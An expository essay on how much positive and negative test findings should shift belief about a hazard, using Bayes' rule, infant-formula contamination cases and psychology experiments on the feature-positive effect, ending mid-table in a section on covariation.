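# Weighing evidence that a hazard is present against evidence that it is absent

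## What a positive finding and a negative finding each tell us

A test for a hazard, a cause able to do harm, either indicates that the hazard is present or does not. Toxicologists, juries, drug regulators and, lately, companies that check AI systems for dangerous abilities have to decide how much each outcome should change their minds. They rarely give the two equal weight. Whether they should is partly a question of probability theory, where there is little dispute. It also depends on human judgement and the consequences of mistakes, which people disagree about.

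NDTV's *Nestle acknowledges delay before baby milk recall* reports that routine checks at a Dutch Nestlé plant found cereulide in infant formula in late November 2025. Certain strains of the bacterium *Bacillus cereus* produce this heat-stable toxin, which causes vomiting. The recalls began on 10 December. The World Health Organization's notice *International food safety event* (2026) states that contaminated products had gone to 99 countries and territories and that ten countries had reported 144 suspected and confirmed cases.

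Health authorities then looked for the toxin in sick infants, but their ability to test for it varied widely. The EU's disease-control centre (ECDC) and food-safety authority (EFSA) collected the results in *Multi-country foodborne event caused by cereulide in infant formula products* (2026). Belgium reported eight infants whose clinical samples contained cereulide. Luxembourg found none in samples from three infants, although one of them had drunk formula that contained it. Denmark had no test for human samples, so when the parents of about 32 infants contacted the food authority about symptoms, nobody could check whether the toxin was the cause.

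There are three states to distinguish: someone found the hazard, someone looked and did not find it, or nobody looked. A table of laboratory-confirmed cases would show zero for both Luxembourg and Denmark, but only Luxembourg's zero is a negative finding, because Denmark did not test for the hazard.

The contamination of the product also went unnoticed for about a year. When a supplier reviewed its past deliveries of the contaminated ingredient, an oil, it dated the contamination to October 2024. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) knew of no earlier report of cereulide in infant formula in the scientific literature, according to its *Product recalls following the detection of cereulide in infant formula* (2026). But WHO notes that laboratories do not routinely test for cereulide, so the absence of reports probably reflects a lack of testing rather than many negative results.

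### Error rates and likelihood ratios

How much a finding should change our beliefs depends on how often the test errs. Sensitivity is the probability that a test gives a positive finding when the hazard is present. Specificity is the probability that it gives a negative finding when the hazard is absent. One minus specificity is the false-positive rate, the share of hazard-free cases in which the test gives a positive finding. A test can have high sensitivity and low specificity, or the reverse. Sensitivity depends partly on how much of the hazard is present. BfR reports that during the recall, German laboratories reworked the standard cereulide method so that it could measure very low levels. A "not detected" result from the reworked method therefore rules out lower levels than the same result from the old one.

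The other input is the prior probability, which is how likely the hazard was before the test. For a disease, this is often the prevalence. *Likelihood ratios*, a guide for clinicians, uses as an example a form of glaucoma that affects about 2.5% of people over 40 in south India. For a patient of that age who visits a general eye clinic there, the prior is 2.5% before the doctor asks any questions or examines them.

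A likelihood ratio measures how many times more probable a finding is if the hazard is present than if it is absent. For the two findings it works out as

- positive finding: sensitivity ÷ false-positive rate
- negative finding: (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity

A likelihood ratio above 1 raises the probability of the hazard, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged. *Five Decades of Infusion Testing in Idiopathic Normal-Pressure Hydrocephalus*, a review of tests for a brain disorder, notes that these ratios are largely independent of how common the condition is, so clinicians can use them in different settings and supply their own prior.

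Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability in the light of evidence, joins the pieces. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it is not. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Then

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

where "posterior" means after the finding. The more familiar version of the theorem, which the philosopher Christopher Stephens sets out in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (2011), is Pr(H|O) = Pr(O|H) × Pr(H) ÷ Pr(O), with H for the hypothesis and O for the observation. Write the same equation for not-H, divide the one by the other, and Pr(O) cancels. What remains is the odds form.

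### One test, both outcomes

Suppose a laboratory's toxin test has a sensitivity of 0.6 and a false-positive rate of 0.02, and that one in ten batches of formula contains the toxin. A positive finding has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 ÷ 0.02 = 30. A negative finding has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.41.

Before testing, the odds that a batch contains the toxin are 1 to 9. A positive finding multiplies them by 30, giving 30 to 9, or a probability of about 77% that the toxin is present. A negative finding multiplies them by 0.41, giving a probability of about 4.3%. Counting batches gives the same answer. Of 1,000 batches, 100 contain the toxin, and the test detects it in 60 of them and misses it in 40. Of the 900 clean batches, the test wrongly flags 18 and passes 882. So 60 of the 78 positive findings are correct, and 40 of the 922 negative findings are wrong.

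It is no accident that the two results land on opposite sides of 10%. The prior is the average of the two possible posteriors, each weighted by how probable that finding is:

Pr(H) = Pr(positive) × Pr(H|positive) + Pr(negative) × Pr(H|negative)

The probability of the hazard before the test is the average of its probabilities after a positive and a negative finding, weighted by how likely each finding is. Here, 0.078 × 0.77 + 0.922 × 0.043 = 0.10. Because an average lies between the values averaged, if a positive finding would raise the probability of the hazard, a negative one must lower it, even if only slightly. Before the test, nobody can expect the result to raise or lower the probability on average.

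Earl Warren, then attorney general of California, broke this rule in February 1942 when he argued that the absence of sabotage by Japanese Americans was ominous because it suggested that saboteurs were waiting for the right moment. Actual sabotage would surely have counted as evidence of a plot too, so by his reasoning nothing could have counted against one. The absence of sabotage may favour a disciplined conspiracy over a sloppy one, but if sabotage would have raised the probability that some conspiracy existed, its absence had to lower that probability.

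The rule fixes the direction of the two shifts, but their sizes can differ. In the example, a positive finding raises the probability by 67 percentage points and a negative one lowers it by less than 6. The shifts balance on average because positives are rare, so 67 points in 7.8% of cases offsets 5.7 points in 92.2% of them. Percentage points can mislead, though, because they depend on the prior as well as on the test. With a prior of 90%, a positive finding from the same test adds about 10 points and a negative one subtracts about 11. The likelihood ratios are still 30 and 0.41, which makes them the better guide to what the test itself contributes.

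Real tests can be just as lopsided. In *Determination of the performance of a novel diagnostic test for Clostridioides difficile*, Li, Dendukuri and colleagues (2025) ran several tests on stool samples from 708 hospital patients in Montreal with suspected infection by a toxin-producing gut bacterium. No perfect reference test exists, so they estimated each test's accuracy with a statistical model of how the results agreed and disagreed. About 14% of the patients had the infection. The conventional test for the toxin had a sensitivity of 48% and a specificity of 99%, which gives a ratio of 48 for a positive finding and roughly 0.53 for a negative one. A positive finding would raise a patient's probability of infection from 14% to about 89%, while a negative one would lower it only to about 8%.

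Another test in the same study, for an enzyme that the bacterium makes whether or not it produces toxin, showed the opposite pattern. Its estimated sensitivity for toxin was 100%, partly because the model assumes that the bacterium is present wherever there is toxin, and its specificity was 91%. A negative finding on this test almost rules out the infection, while a positive one raises the probability only to about 64%. Positive findings are therefore not inherently stronger evidence than negative ones.

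### The motto about absent evidence

If a sign is more probable when a thing exists than when it does not, then searching for the sign and not finding it lowers the probability that the thing exists. Sherlock Holmes reasoned this way when a dog did not bark at night, and he concluded that the visitor was probably not a stranger. People who report finding nothing are often told that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary, said this in 2002 about the United Nations inspectors' failure to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, and the astronomer Carl Sagan said it about intelligent life on other planets. Stephens argues that the saying is false in cases like these, taking "absence of evidence" to mean that somebody searched for a sign and did not find it, and "evidence of absence" to mean that this failure makes the thing less probable.

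The argument holds only if the searcher is not already certain and takes into account everything relevant that he or she knows. Stephens imagines looking for bear tracks in the snow around a cabin. Finding none is normally evidence that no bear came. It stops being evidence if a friend staying in the cabin likes to cover up the tracks, because then the snow will be smooth whether or not a bear came.

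The condition also fails when nobody looks. A person who never goes outside sees no tracks whether or not a bear came, so seeing none has a likelihood ratio of 1. The motto is right in such cases. For example, US rules require formula makers to test the finished product for *Cronobacter* and *Salmonella*, but not for the toxin that causes botulism, as Consumer Reports noted after an outbreak of infant botulism in 2025. Parents could therefore learn almost nothing about botulism from knowing that a can had passed every required test.

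The motto is also right in a logical sense, since a failed search seldom proves anything. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traced that outbreak to formula from the company ByHeart, and its *Outbreak Investigation of Infant Botulism* (2025) warned that "a negative test result does not rule out the presence of the bacteria". That is true, but the negative result may still have made the presence of the bacteria less likely.

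Stephens concedes that his argument gives only the direction of the change and not its size, which is a large concession in practice. A test with a sensitivity of 0.03 and a false-positive rate of 0.02 meets his condition, but a negative finding from it has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 and would lower a prior of 10% only to 9.9%. Someone who answers such a finding with the motto "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is strictly wrong but right for practical purposes. Stephens suspects that part of the motto's appeal comes from statistics, where a poorly designed drug trial may find no difference between drug and placebo without giving good grounds to conclude that there is none. A better motto would be that a negative finding is stronger evidence of absence the more likely the search was to find the hazard if it was present.

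### Belief, scrutiny and action

So far, "weight" has meant how much a finding changes belief. People also treat positive and negative findings unequally in how closely they check a study and in how much evidence they require before they act. In arguments about hazards, people often shift from one of these three issues to another.

In the botulism investigation, FDA explained that a preliminary positive result needed confirmatory tests and that the whole process could take two weeks or more. There is good reason to recheck positives, but rechecking only positives makes a final positive stronger evidence and a final negative weaker evidence. If the test from the worked example is used this way, so that a batch counts as positive only when two tests in a row flag it, and the two tests err independently, sensitivity falls from 0.6 to 0.36 and the false-positive rate from 0.02 to 0.0004. The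 likelihood ratio of a positive finding rises from 30 to 900, while that of a negative finding weakens from 0.41 to 0.64. If a laboratory publishes its procedure, everyone can correct for this. A reader who looks for flaws only in the studies he dislikes is doing something similar, but nobody can work out the resulting error rates, and he may not notice that he is doing it.

Whether to act on a finding depends on the probability of hazard and on the decision threshold, which is the probability above which a precaution is justified. ByHeart found the bacterium in six of 36 samples of its formula, and most of the samples that FDA tested were negative in preliminary results. The company recalled everything it made, and FDA told parents not to use any of it, whatever the tests had found. Both could have taken the negative findings into account and still made these decisions. Botulism can kill,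 and a parent can usually buy another brand, so the threshold is very low. If it were 1%, a batch whose probability of hazard had dropped from 10% to 4.3% after a clean test should still be thrown away.

The cereulide case led to a dispute of this kind. The French newspaper Le Monde reported, according to NDTV, that Nestlé had found traces of the toxin ten days before the first recalls and had waited for a health-risk analysis before informing regulators. Nestlé denied negligence and said that regulations set no maximum limit for cereulide. The dispute was about how much more one should know before acting on the positive finding, not about the finding itself. European authorities later set a reference dose for infants from an experiment on shrews. According to BfR, they divided the result by an uncertainty factor of 100 and then by a further 3 because infants are vulnerable. These factors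 build caution into the level that triggers a response without changing the measurements.

There are four serious views on the unequal weight given to positive and negative findings. One is that people give too little weight to absence because of what psychologists call the feature-positive effect, a tendency to learn from and rely on what is present more than on what is absent. A second is that the unequal weight is correct when a test misses hazards more often than it raises false alarms, because its positive findings should then change our beliefs more. A third, more openly moral view is that we should believe reports of danger more readily than reports of safety, since trusting something harmful usually does more harm than avoiding something harmless. Finally, some critics of regulators think that agencies do the opposite in practice and accept evidence of safety too easily.

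## The case that people give too little weight to absence

The absence of a clue has a likelihood ratio, just as its presence does, and can be equally informative. Many psychologists think people still give absence too little weight.

Sometimes the same finding can be worded as a presence or an absence. Cherubini, Rusconi and colleagues, in *Missing the dog that failed to bark in the nighttime*, mention a patient with symptoms of an overactive thyroid. Bulging eyes would suggest Graves' disease, one of the possible causes. A doctor who doesn't find them can write "eyes normal", which records something present, or "no bulging eyes", which records something absent. Both notes are equally strong evidence against Graves' disease, so a doctor who gives less weight to the second is being swayed by the wording.

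A witness's failure to identify the suspect in a police line-up can be stronger evidence than an identification. *The Feature Positive Effect in Legal Decision Making* (Eerland, 2012), a dissertation from Rotterdam, describes how the psychologists Wells and Lindsay reworked the data from a line-up experiment in 1980. When the culprit was in the line-up, 84% of witnesses identified him and 16% did not. When an innocent suspect took his place, 60% identified the innocent man and 40% did not. An identification was thus 1.4 times as probable if the suspect was guilty (84 ÷ 60), while a failure to identify him was 2.5 times as probable if he was innocent (40 ÷ 16). A false-identification rate of 60% is very high, and identifications would be stronger evidence if it were lower, but non-identifications would still be worth considering. Eerland cites an observation from 1973 that witnesses who identified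 the suspect appeared in court, while those who failed to identify him did not.

### Learning from what is missing

The feature-positive effect gets its name from experiments with pigeons that Jenkins and Sainsbury described in 1969 and 1970. The birds had to tell apart two displays that differed in a single feature. In one version, the display with the feature signaled food, and in the other, the display without it did. Both versions contained the same information, yet the pigeons learned more easily when the feature signaled food. According to Eerland, other researchers later found the effect in rats and monkeys, and Sainsbury found it in children of four and five.

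Newman, Wolff and Hearst (1980) looked for the effect in college students. A typical card showed two groups of three letters. The student chose the group they thought was "good", was told whether the answer was right, and tried to work out the rule over a series of cards. Students discovered the rule quite easily when the presence of a particular letter made a group good, but could not discover it when the absence of that letter did. The researchers changed the materials, instructions and feedback over six experiments and found a strong effect every time.

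It made sense, though, for these students to begin with the letters that were present. A group of three letters lacks every other letter of the alphabet, so a person looking for the rule may have many more absences than presences to check. The experiments show that people struggle to notice which absence matters. Someone who reads "cereulide not detected" in a laboratory report does not have that problem, because the phrase identifies the missing substance.

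Judgements about causes are a closer parallel, because the absences can be shown explicitly. Suppose health officers ask the parents of 150 infants whether their child drank formula from a suspect batch and whether the child vomited.

| | Vomited | Did not vomit |
|---|---|---|
| Drank from the batch | 60 | 40 |
| Did not drink from it | 30 | 20 |

Of the 100 infants who drank from the batch, 60 vomited. Of the 50 who did not drink from it, 30 vomited. Both rates are 60%, so these figures give no reason to blame the batch. This comparison requires all four cells of the table. If the bottom-right cell, which counts the healthy infants who did not drink from the batch, held 270 instead of 20, the vomiting rate among those who did not drink from it would be 10%. The batch would then look very suspicious, even though the number of sick infants would be the same.

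Kao and Wasserman (1993), Mandel and Lehman (1998) and others found that people give the most weight to cases in which the cause and the effect are both present, and less to cases in which one or both are absent. In the table above, they would pay most attention to the 60 sick infants who drank from the batch. Cherubini and colleagues note that this weighting may be reasonable when causes and effects are rare, but that in other settings it makes people see connections that do not exist.

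### Two decks of cards

Cherubini and colleagues tested how people decide between two hypotheses when they are given a list of the evidence and the probability of each piece, a task somewhat different from learning a rule or judging a cause. They gave 126 students in Milan 18 problems each about two decks of 100 cards. Every card had a few letters on it, or none. For each problem, a table showed how common each letter was in each deck, and the instructions explained that the letters occurred independently of one another. The experimenter had supposedly picked a deck at random and drawn one card. Participants learned which letters were on the card and which were not, then answered "deck 1", "deck 2" or "equiprobable".

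In every problem, the letters on the card favoured one deck and the missing letters favoured the other. The letters on the card were stronger evidence in six problems, the missing letters were stronger in another six, and the two were equally strong in the last six.

One of the problems used these decks:

| Cards with the letter | B | C | D | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deck 1 | 90 | 70 | 95 | 96 |
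| Deck 2 | 2 | 22 | 10 | 10 |

The card has a B and a C, but no D and no F. The likelihood ratios are

- B present: 0.90 ÷ 0.02 = 45 in favour of deck 1
- C present: 0.70 ÷ 0.22 = 3.2 in favour of deck 1
- D absent: 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18 in favour of deck 2
- F absent: 0.90 ÷ 0.04 = 22.5 in favour of deck 2

Because the letters are independent, we can multiply their likelihood ratios. The present letters favour deck 1 by about 143 to 1, and the absent letters favour deck 2 by 405 to 1. The decks were equally likely at the start, so the final odds are about 405 to 143 for deck 2, a probability of about 74%.

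Most participants got problems like this one wrong. The averages over all 126 of them were as follows (rows may not add up to 100% because of rounding).

| Stronger evidence | Chose the deck favoured by present letters | Chose the deck favoured by absent letters | Chose "equiprobable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present letters | 64% (correct) | 21% | 15% |
| Absent letters | 57% | 27% (correct) | 15% |
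| Neither | 40% | 31% | 29% (correct) |

Random guessing would give a third in each column. Participants were right almost two times in three when the present letters were stronger, but did worse than chance when the absent letters were stronger. People who ignored the absent letters completely would choose the deck favoured by the present letters about equally often in the first two rows. Participants chose it 64% and 57% of the time, which is not far from equal.

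Still, these figures measure how often people erred, and a small bias can produce many errors when the evidence is nearly balanced. In the problem above, the odds of 143 to 1 from the present letters equal about 7.2 doublings, and the odds of 405 to 1 from the absent letters equal about 8.7. Someone who gave the absent letters only four-fifths of their proper weight would count 6.9 doublings for them and choose the wrong deck. But if everyone had discounted absence by that much, the two sides would have looked almost equal and the answers should have split roughly evenly. Participants chose the wrong deck about twice as often as the right one, so many of them probably discounted the absent letters more heavily.

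People may give absent letters too little weight simply because using them takes arithmetic. If a table shows that 95 cards in deck 1 have a D, people must subtract from 100 to learn that 5 do not. Cherubini and colleagues therefore ran three studies with 42 students each. The first group saw how many cards had each letter, the second saw how many had it and how many lacked it, and the third saw only how many lacked it. When the absent letters were the stronger evidence, the three groups were right 33%, 24% and 25% of the time. When the present letters were stronger, they were right 65%, 68% and 60% of the time. The format had no significant effect on accuracy. This is probably the paper's most impressive result, because students in the third study had to subtract to use the present letters and still preferred them. The studies ran one after another, without random assignment, but the students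 came from the same pool.

The team also tested whether people notice absences when absences are rare. When the absent letters were the stronger evidence, accuracy was 29% on cards with three present letters and two absent ones, 27% on cards with two present and three absent, and 26% on cards with two of each. Rarer absences clearly weakened the preference for present letters only in the balanced problems. This was a mild test, because two absent letters out of five are not very rare.

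Participants were also slightly more confident when they chose the deck favoured by the present letters. Across the 18 problems, average confidence rose with the number of people who made that choice, but was not significantly related to the number who were right.

Another of the paper's arguments is weaker. Cherubini and colleagues report that the stronger the present letters were, the more people followed them (a correlation of 0.85), while the stronger the absent letters were, the fewer people followed the absent letters (−0.51). They conclude that people are sensitive mostly to the strength of present clues. But they had made the two sets of letters in each problem almost equally strong, so a problem with strong present letters also had strong absent ones. The correlations therefore show that people sided with presence when both sets were strong, but not which set people were responding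 to.

### Evidence about a suspect

Eerland became interested in the effect because of a Dutch miscarriage of justice. In 2001 a court convicted a man of raping and murdering a ten-year-old girl, although investigators had found none of his DNA at the scene. He had confessed during a long interrogation but soon retracted his confession. He went free about four years later, after another man, whose DNA was at the scene, admitted the crime. The judges clearly gave the missing DNA too little weight, but they may also have given the confession too much, and one case is not enough to separate the two mistakes.

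Eerland and Rassin gave 188 Dutch law students a 22-page file about a fistfight in which a young man was suspected of assault. A control group read only the file. Four other groups also read about three further investigations. Two of these groups read that the police had looked for incriminating evidence, such as the suspect's fingerprints on the clothes of the victim and his girlfriend. One group was told that the police had found it, and the other that they had not. The remaining two groups read that the police had looked for exonerating evidence, such as an ulterior motive behind a witness's testimony, and again one group was told that they had found it and the other that they had not. Each student then estimated the probability of guilt and said whether they would convict.

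| Added to the file | Mean estimate of guilt | Would convict |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% | 58% |
| Incriminating evidence, found | 84% | 83% |
| Incriminating evidence, not found | 67% | 42% |
| Exonerating evidence, found | 63% | 32% |
| Exonerating evidence, not found | 71% | 46% |

Finding incriminating evidence raised the estimate of guilt by about 15 points, while searching for it and not finding it lowered the estimate by less than 2. Finding exonerating evidence shifted the estimate by about 5 points, and failing to find it shifted the estimate by about 2.5. In both cases, finding the evidence changed the estimate more, as the feature-positive effect predicts.

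The support is weaker than it looks. The overall difference between finding and not finding evidence just missed statistical significance (p = 0.07), and most of it came from the one group that read about successful searches for incriminating evidence. The verdicts were also less lopsided than the estimates. Compared with the control group, finding incriminating evidence raised the conviction rate by 25 percentage points, and failing to find it lowered the rate by 16. Eerland and Rassin themselves say that the conviction rates look fairly rational and show no feature-positive effect.

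Another problem with calling the students biased is that nobody knew how likely the police were to find fingerprints if the suspect was guilty. Cloth often does not hold usable prints, so a student who barely reacted to their absence may have been right. Pilot participants had judged the found and missing evidence to be equally informative, but their opinions do not establish how often such searches succeed.

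For a more direct comparison, Eerland later wrote two versions of a story about an attack on a barkeeper, each with 32 reports of evidence. Whatever the police found in one version, they failed to find in the other. For example, the suspect appeared on the bar's security footage in only one version. Students gave a new estimate of guilt after each report. On average, reports that evidence was found moved the estimate by 3.5 points, and reports that it was not found moved it by 2.4. If both kinds of report were equally diagnostic, students gave absence about two-thirds of the weight they gave presence, so they underweighted it but did not ignore it. But Eerland concedes that finding something is sometimes more diagnostic than not finding it, and this experiment also had no independent measure of how diagnostic the evidence was.

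### Attention, memory and what people look for

*Out of sight, out of mind* (Eerland, Post and colleagues, 2012) used eye tracking to test the simplest explanation for the effect, that readers pass quickly over reports that a search failed. Students read the fistfight file and then 32 sentences about further investigations, each of which reported evidence as either present or absent. They spent slightly longer on the absent versions, about 60 milliseconds longer on the words that differed, so they had not skipped the reports of absence. The researchers take this to mean that absence is harder to process.

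Afterwards the participants wrote down what they remembered and what they had used to judge the suspect. For exonerating investigations, they recalled 39% of the sentences about present evidence and 20% of those about absent evidence. For incriminating investigations, they recalled 29% of each, but reported using 21% of the sentences about present evidence and only 13% of those about absent evidence. Poor memory therefore cannot be the whole explanation either, since they used absent evidence less even when they remembered it equally well.

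The team prefers an explanation based on the mental picture people form when they read. A reader of "Mary wished she had baked bread but not cookies" understands that Mary baked cookies. In an earlier experiment by Kaup and Zwaan (2003), cookies were less active than bread in readers' minds half a second after such a sentence, but more active after a second and a half. The word "not" had a brief effect, while what was present in the imagined scene stayed accessible. On this account, a fingerprint becomes part of the picture people form of a crime, but a missing fingerprint adds nothing to it.

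Eerland and Rassin then tested two other explanations. In one experiment, some students read every sentence aloud three times so that they could not process the absent evidence superficially. They still remembered more of the present evidence (45%) than of the absent evidence (41%), compared with 38% and 31% for students who read each sentence once. In another experiment, students had to keep four digits in mind while they read. If absence takes up more working memory, they should have made more mistakes with the digits after reading about missing evidence, but they did not. Eerland and Rassin conclude that neither shallow processing nor memory load causes the effect, though with 56 and 41 participants they could easily have missed a modest contribution from either.

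The way people gather evidence can make the neglect of absence more harmful. Psychologists use the term "positive testing" for the habit of looking for things that would be more probable if one's hypothesis were true, as when somebody who suspects a toxin tests for it. This is fine as long as a negative finding lowers the suspicion as much as it should. In the worked example earlier, a tester who ignored negative findings would stay at 10% after a negative finding but still go up to 77% after a positive one. The average belief after testing would be 0.078 × 0.77 + 0.922 × 0.10, or about 15%, so running the test would make the tester more suspicious on average. Cherubini and colleagues point out that positive testing and the feature-positive effect could together produce confirmation bias, the tendency to end up too sure of whatever one set out to test.

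In that example, neglecting absence makes people overrate a hazard, but it can also make them underrate one. When a smoke alarm stays silent during a fire drill, the missing sound is the sign of danger, and a person who overlooks it will feel too safe. The feature-positive effect is a bias towards whatever is present, so it favours belief in danger only when the sign of danger is something present.

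### Warning people

Telling people that missing evidence matters may make them notice it without changing their conclusions. In the first of two experiments, Eerland and Rassin gave 66 students a file that contained both found and missing evidence. Before judging the suspect, half of them read that failing to find evidence can be as diagnostic of innocence as finding it is of guilt. The others read an irrelevant instruction. Students who had read the warning were much more likely to mention at least one missing piece of evidence among their reasons, but their estimates of guilt hardly differed from the others' (72% against 76%, a difference well within chance).

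The second experiment used a longer warning, which explained that people tend to underweight absent evidence and gave DNA as an example. It also used a different case, a double murder with little evidence against the suspect. This time the warned students gave a mean estimate of 38.5%, compared with 45.6% for the others, a statistically significant difference. One of the 37 warned students and four of the 32 others would have convicted, too few to show a difference in verdicts.

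Eerland presents this as a reduction of the feature-positive effect, but it may be ordinary caution. The warning implied that people are too ready to believe in guilt, so students may have lowered their estimates without thinking about any particular absence. A better test would use a case in which the missing evidence points to guilt, such as a suspect who claims to have been in a shop whose cameras did not record him. If the warning teaches people to weigh absence, it should then raise their estimates of guilt.

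### From students to doctors

Nearly all of this evidence comes from university students who judged invented cases, with nothing at stake. Eerland points out that professional judges decide criminal cases in the Netherlands, and that none took part in her experiments. She sees little reason to think they judge guilt differently from lay people, but she did not test this. Cherubini and colleagues say their problems were too abstract to show how much the effect matters in practice, where people can draw on what they know about how clues are related.

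Research outside these experiments suggests that people can use absence as evidence. Jenkins and Schuller (2007) gave mock jurors the transcript of a trial in which a woman accused a man of drugging and assaulting her. Jurors who also read that tests had found no drugs in her blood or urine thought the defendant less likely to be guilty than jurors who saw no forensic report. The effect disappeared when an expert added that a negative result does not completely rule out drugging.

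In 1981 Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead studied how well physicians in a working clinic judged the predictive value of symptoms, including symptoms that a patient did not have. They found no significant tendency to underrate the absent symptoms, and this is the result that counts most against the view that people neglect absence. Cherubini and colleagues searched for earlier work on the question and found no other study that had tested it directly.

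Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead were cautious about their result because symptoms in real patients are correlated. If symptom X is missing whenever an important symptom Y is present, a doctor who attends only to Y will seem to be using the absence of X. The study therefore had a limited chance of detecting neglect of absent symptoms even if it occurred, so its negative finding should count for less. The same correlation would also protect patients, because a doctor who overlooks a missing symptom loses little if a present one provides the same information. But the parent of an infant whose sample tested negative for cereulide may have no such second sign.

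## The case that the difference follows from how tests work

People who give a negative finding less weight than a positive one may be judging the test correctly. Many tests miss hazards more often than they raise false alarms, and a negative finding from such a test is weaker evidence than a positive one. Someone who followed Bayes' rule exactly would also weigh the two unequally, so the difference in weight may not be a bias.

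### The exact condition

Write s for sensitivity and c for specificity. A positive finding multiplies the odds of the hazard by s ÷ (1 − c), and a negative finding divides them by c ÷ (1 − s). A test is informative if positive findings are more probable when the hazard is present than when it is absent, which means that s > 1 − c, or s + c > 1. For an informative test both of these factors are above 1, so the larger one belongs to the finding that moves the odds further. The positive finding moves them further if

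s ÷ (1 − c) > c ÷ (1 − s)

Multiplying out gives s(1 − s) > c(1 − c), which rearranges to

(c − s)(s + c − 1) > 0

The second bracket is positive for every informative test, so the inequality holds exactly when c > s. Whatever the prior odds, a positive finding therefore moves them further than a negative one if and only if specificity exceeds sensitivity. If sensitivity is higher, the negative finding moves them further.

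The averaging rule from the first section gives the same result with less algebra. Suppose the probability of a hazard is 50% before the test. If specificity exceeds sensitivity, fewer than half of all findings will be positive. Since the expected change in probability is zero, the rarer positive finding must change the probability more than a negative one does.

Research studies usually meet the condition by design. Statisticians call a study's sensitivity its power, the probability of a statistically significant result if an effect of the assumed size is real. Researchers conventionally aim for a power of 80% and accept a false-positive rate of 5%. As *Replication of null results* points out, a study with 80% power still misses a real effect of the assumed size 20% of the time. The table shows how much each finding changes the odds, and the probability it gives from a prior of 50%. The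 bottom row swaps the two error rates.

| | Positive finding | Negative finding |
|---|---|---|
| Misses 20%, false alarms 5% | odds × 16 (to 94%) | odds ÷ 4.75 (to 17%) |
| Misses 5%, false alarms 20% | odds × 4.75 (to 83%) | odds ÷ 16 (to 6%) |

Both rows can describe the same instrument. Suppose a laboratory measures a chemical whose level varies from batch to batch but is higher on average in contaminated ones. If it calls a batch positive only when the level is very high, it will raise few false alarms but miss some contaminated batches. If it lowers the cutoff, it will miss fewer contaminated batches but raise more false alarms. When the levels in clean and contaminated batches follow bell curves of equal width, with centres about 2.5 standard deviations apart, one cutoff gives the top row and a lower one gives the bottom row.

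Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, note that many clinical and psychological tests have higher specificity than sensitivity. This asymmetry results partly from where people choose to set the cutoff. That choice depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is, which probability theory cannot determine.

Each error rate also mainly affects one kind of finding. If researchers halve the false-positive rate in the top row to 2.5%, the factor for a positive finding doubles to 32, but the factor for a negative finding only rises from 4.75 to 4.9. If they halve the miss rate instead, the factor for a negative finding doubles to 9.5, and the factor for a positive finding only rises to 18. Extra safeguards against false alarms therefore barely help someone who wants to rely on a negative finding.

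### Studies too small to find much

A study can fall far short of 80% power, especially if it is small. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, a note for doctors, Altman and Bland (1995) warned that misreading non-significant results was a far greater problem than making too much of significant ones. Alderson (2004), in an editorial of the same title, recalls that they objected to calling studies with non-significant results "negative" because the studies may have been too small to exclude important differences.

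Suppose 10% of untreated patients develop a complication, and a trial compares patients who take a drug with an equal number who do not. The chance that the trial finds a significant difference depends on the size of the trial and on how harmful the drug is.

| True rate with the drug | Patients in each group | Chance of a significant difference | Finding none divides the odds of this harm by |
|---|---|---|---|
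| 15% | 100 | 19% | 1.2 |
| 15% | 700 | 81% | 5 |
| 30% | 100 | 95% | 18 |

If a trial with 100 patients in each group finds no significant difference in complications, that is strong evidence that the drug does not triple their rate, but almost no evidence that it does not raise the rate by half. The statement that a trial found no harm is therefore incomplete without the size of the harm it could have detected. Doctors who ignore a small trial's failure to find a moderate increase in complications are giving that result about the right weight.

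A confidence interval shows the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, and so which effects a study has not ruled out. In the letter *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence*, Altman and Bland (2004) criticised a trial whose investigators had concluded that removing the adenoids was not effective against further ear infections. The interval was still compatible with a reduction of 18 percentage points. The investigators had been looking for a reduction of 25 points, so they had some reason to be disappointed, but the result did not justify concluding that the operation did nothing.

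The mistake is more worrying when the question is whether something does harm. Polinski and colleagues infected wild salmon with two viruses in a laboratory to see whether fighting them off had measurable costs for the fish. There is a dispute about whether one of the viruses, PRV, threatens wild salmon. The researchers rejected all three of their hypotheses about such costs because the results were not statistically significant. *Next steps after airing disagreement on a scientific issue with policy implications* objects that they treated absence of evidence as evidence of absence. The objection is correct about the reasoning, but it does not show that PRV is harmful. How much the experiment should reassure anyone depends on how large a cost it could have detected.

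In *Saying 'no' with confidence*, a guide for biologists, Halsey (2025) explains that conventional significance testing can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but not for it. A p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if there is no effect. It doesn't account for how probable the data would be if there were an effect, which a likelihood ratio requires. Halsey recommends methods that do, including the Bayes factor, a likelihood ratio that averages over the possible sizes of the effect.

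*A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* applies Bayes factors to fertility trials. It counts a factor below 1/3 as evidence of absence and a factor near 1 as absence of evidence. By that standard, finding no significant difference with 700 patients in each group (a factor of about 1/5) would be evidence that the drug does not raise the complication rate to 15%. The same finding with 100 patients in each group (a factor of about 1/1.2) would be an absence of evidence. The cutoff of 1/3 is only a convention, but it distinguishes two kinds of result that are both called "negative".

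### Why rare coincidences are informative

The neglect of absence in judgements about causes may have a different justification. People who judge whether a batch of formula makes infants vomit pay most attention to infants who drank it and vomited, and least to infants who did neither. In *A Bayesian view of covariation assessment* (2007), McKenzie and Mikkelsen argue that this makes sense if both drinking from the batch and vomiting are rare.

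Suppose one infant in ten drank from the batch and one in ten vomited. If the two are unrelated, 10% of the 10% who drank from it will have vomited, or 1% of all infants. If instead there is a correlation of 0.5, the share who did both rises by 0.5 × √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 4.5 percentage points. So does the share who did neither, while the other two groups shrink by the same amount. Per 1,000 infants, that gives

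| | If unrelated | If correlated at 0.5 | Likelihood ratio for a correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
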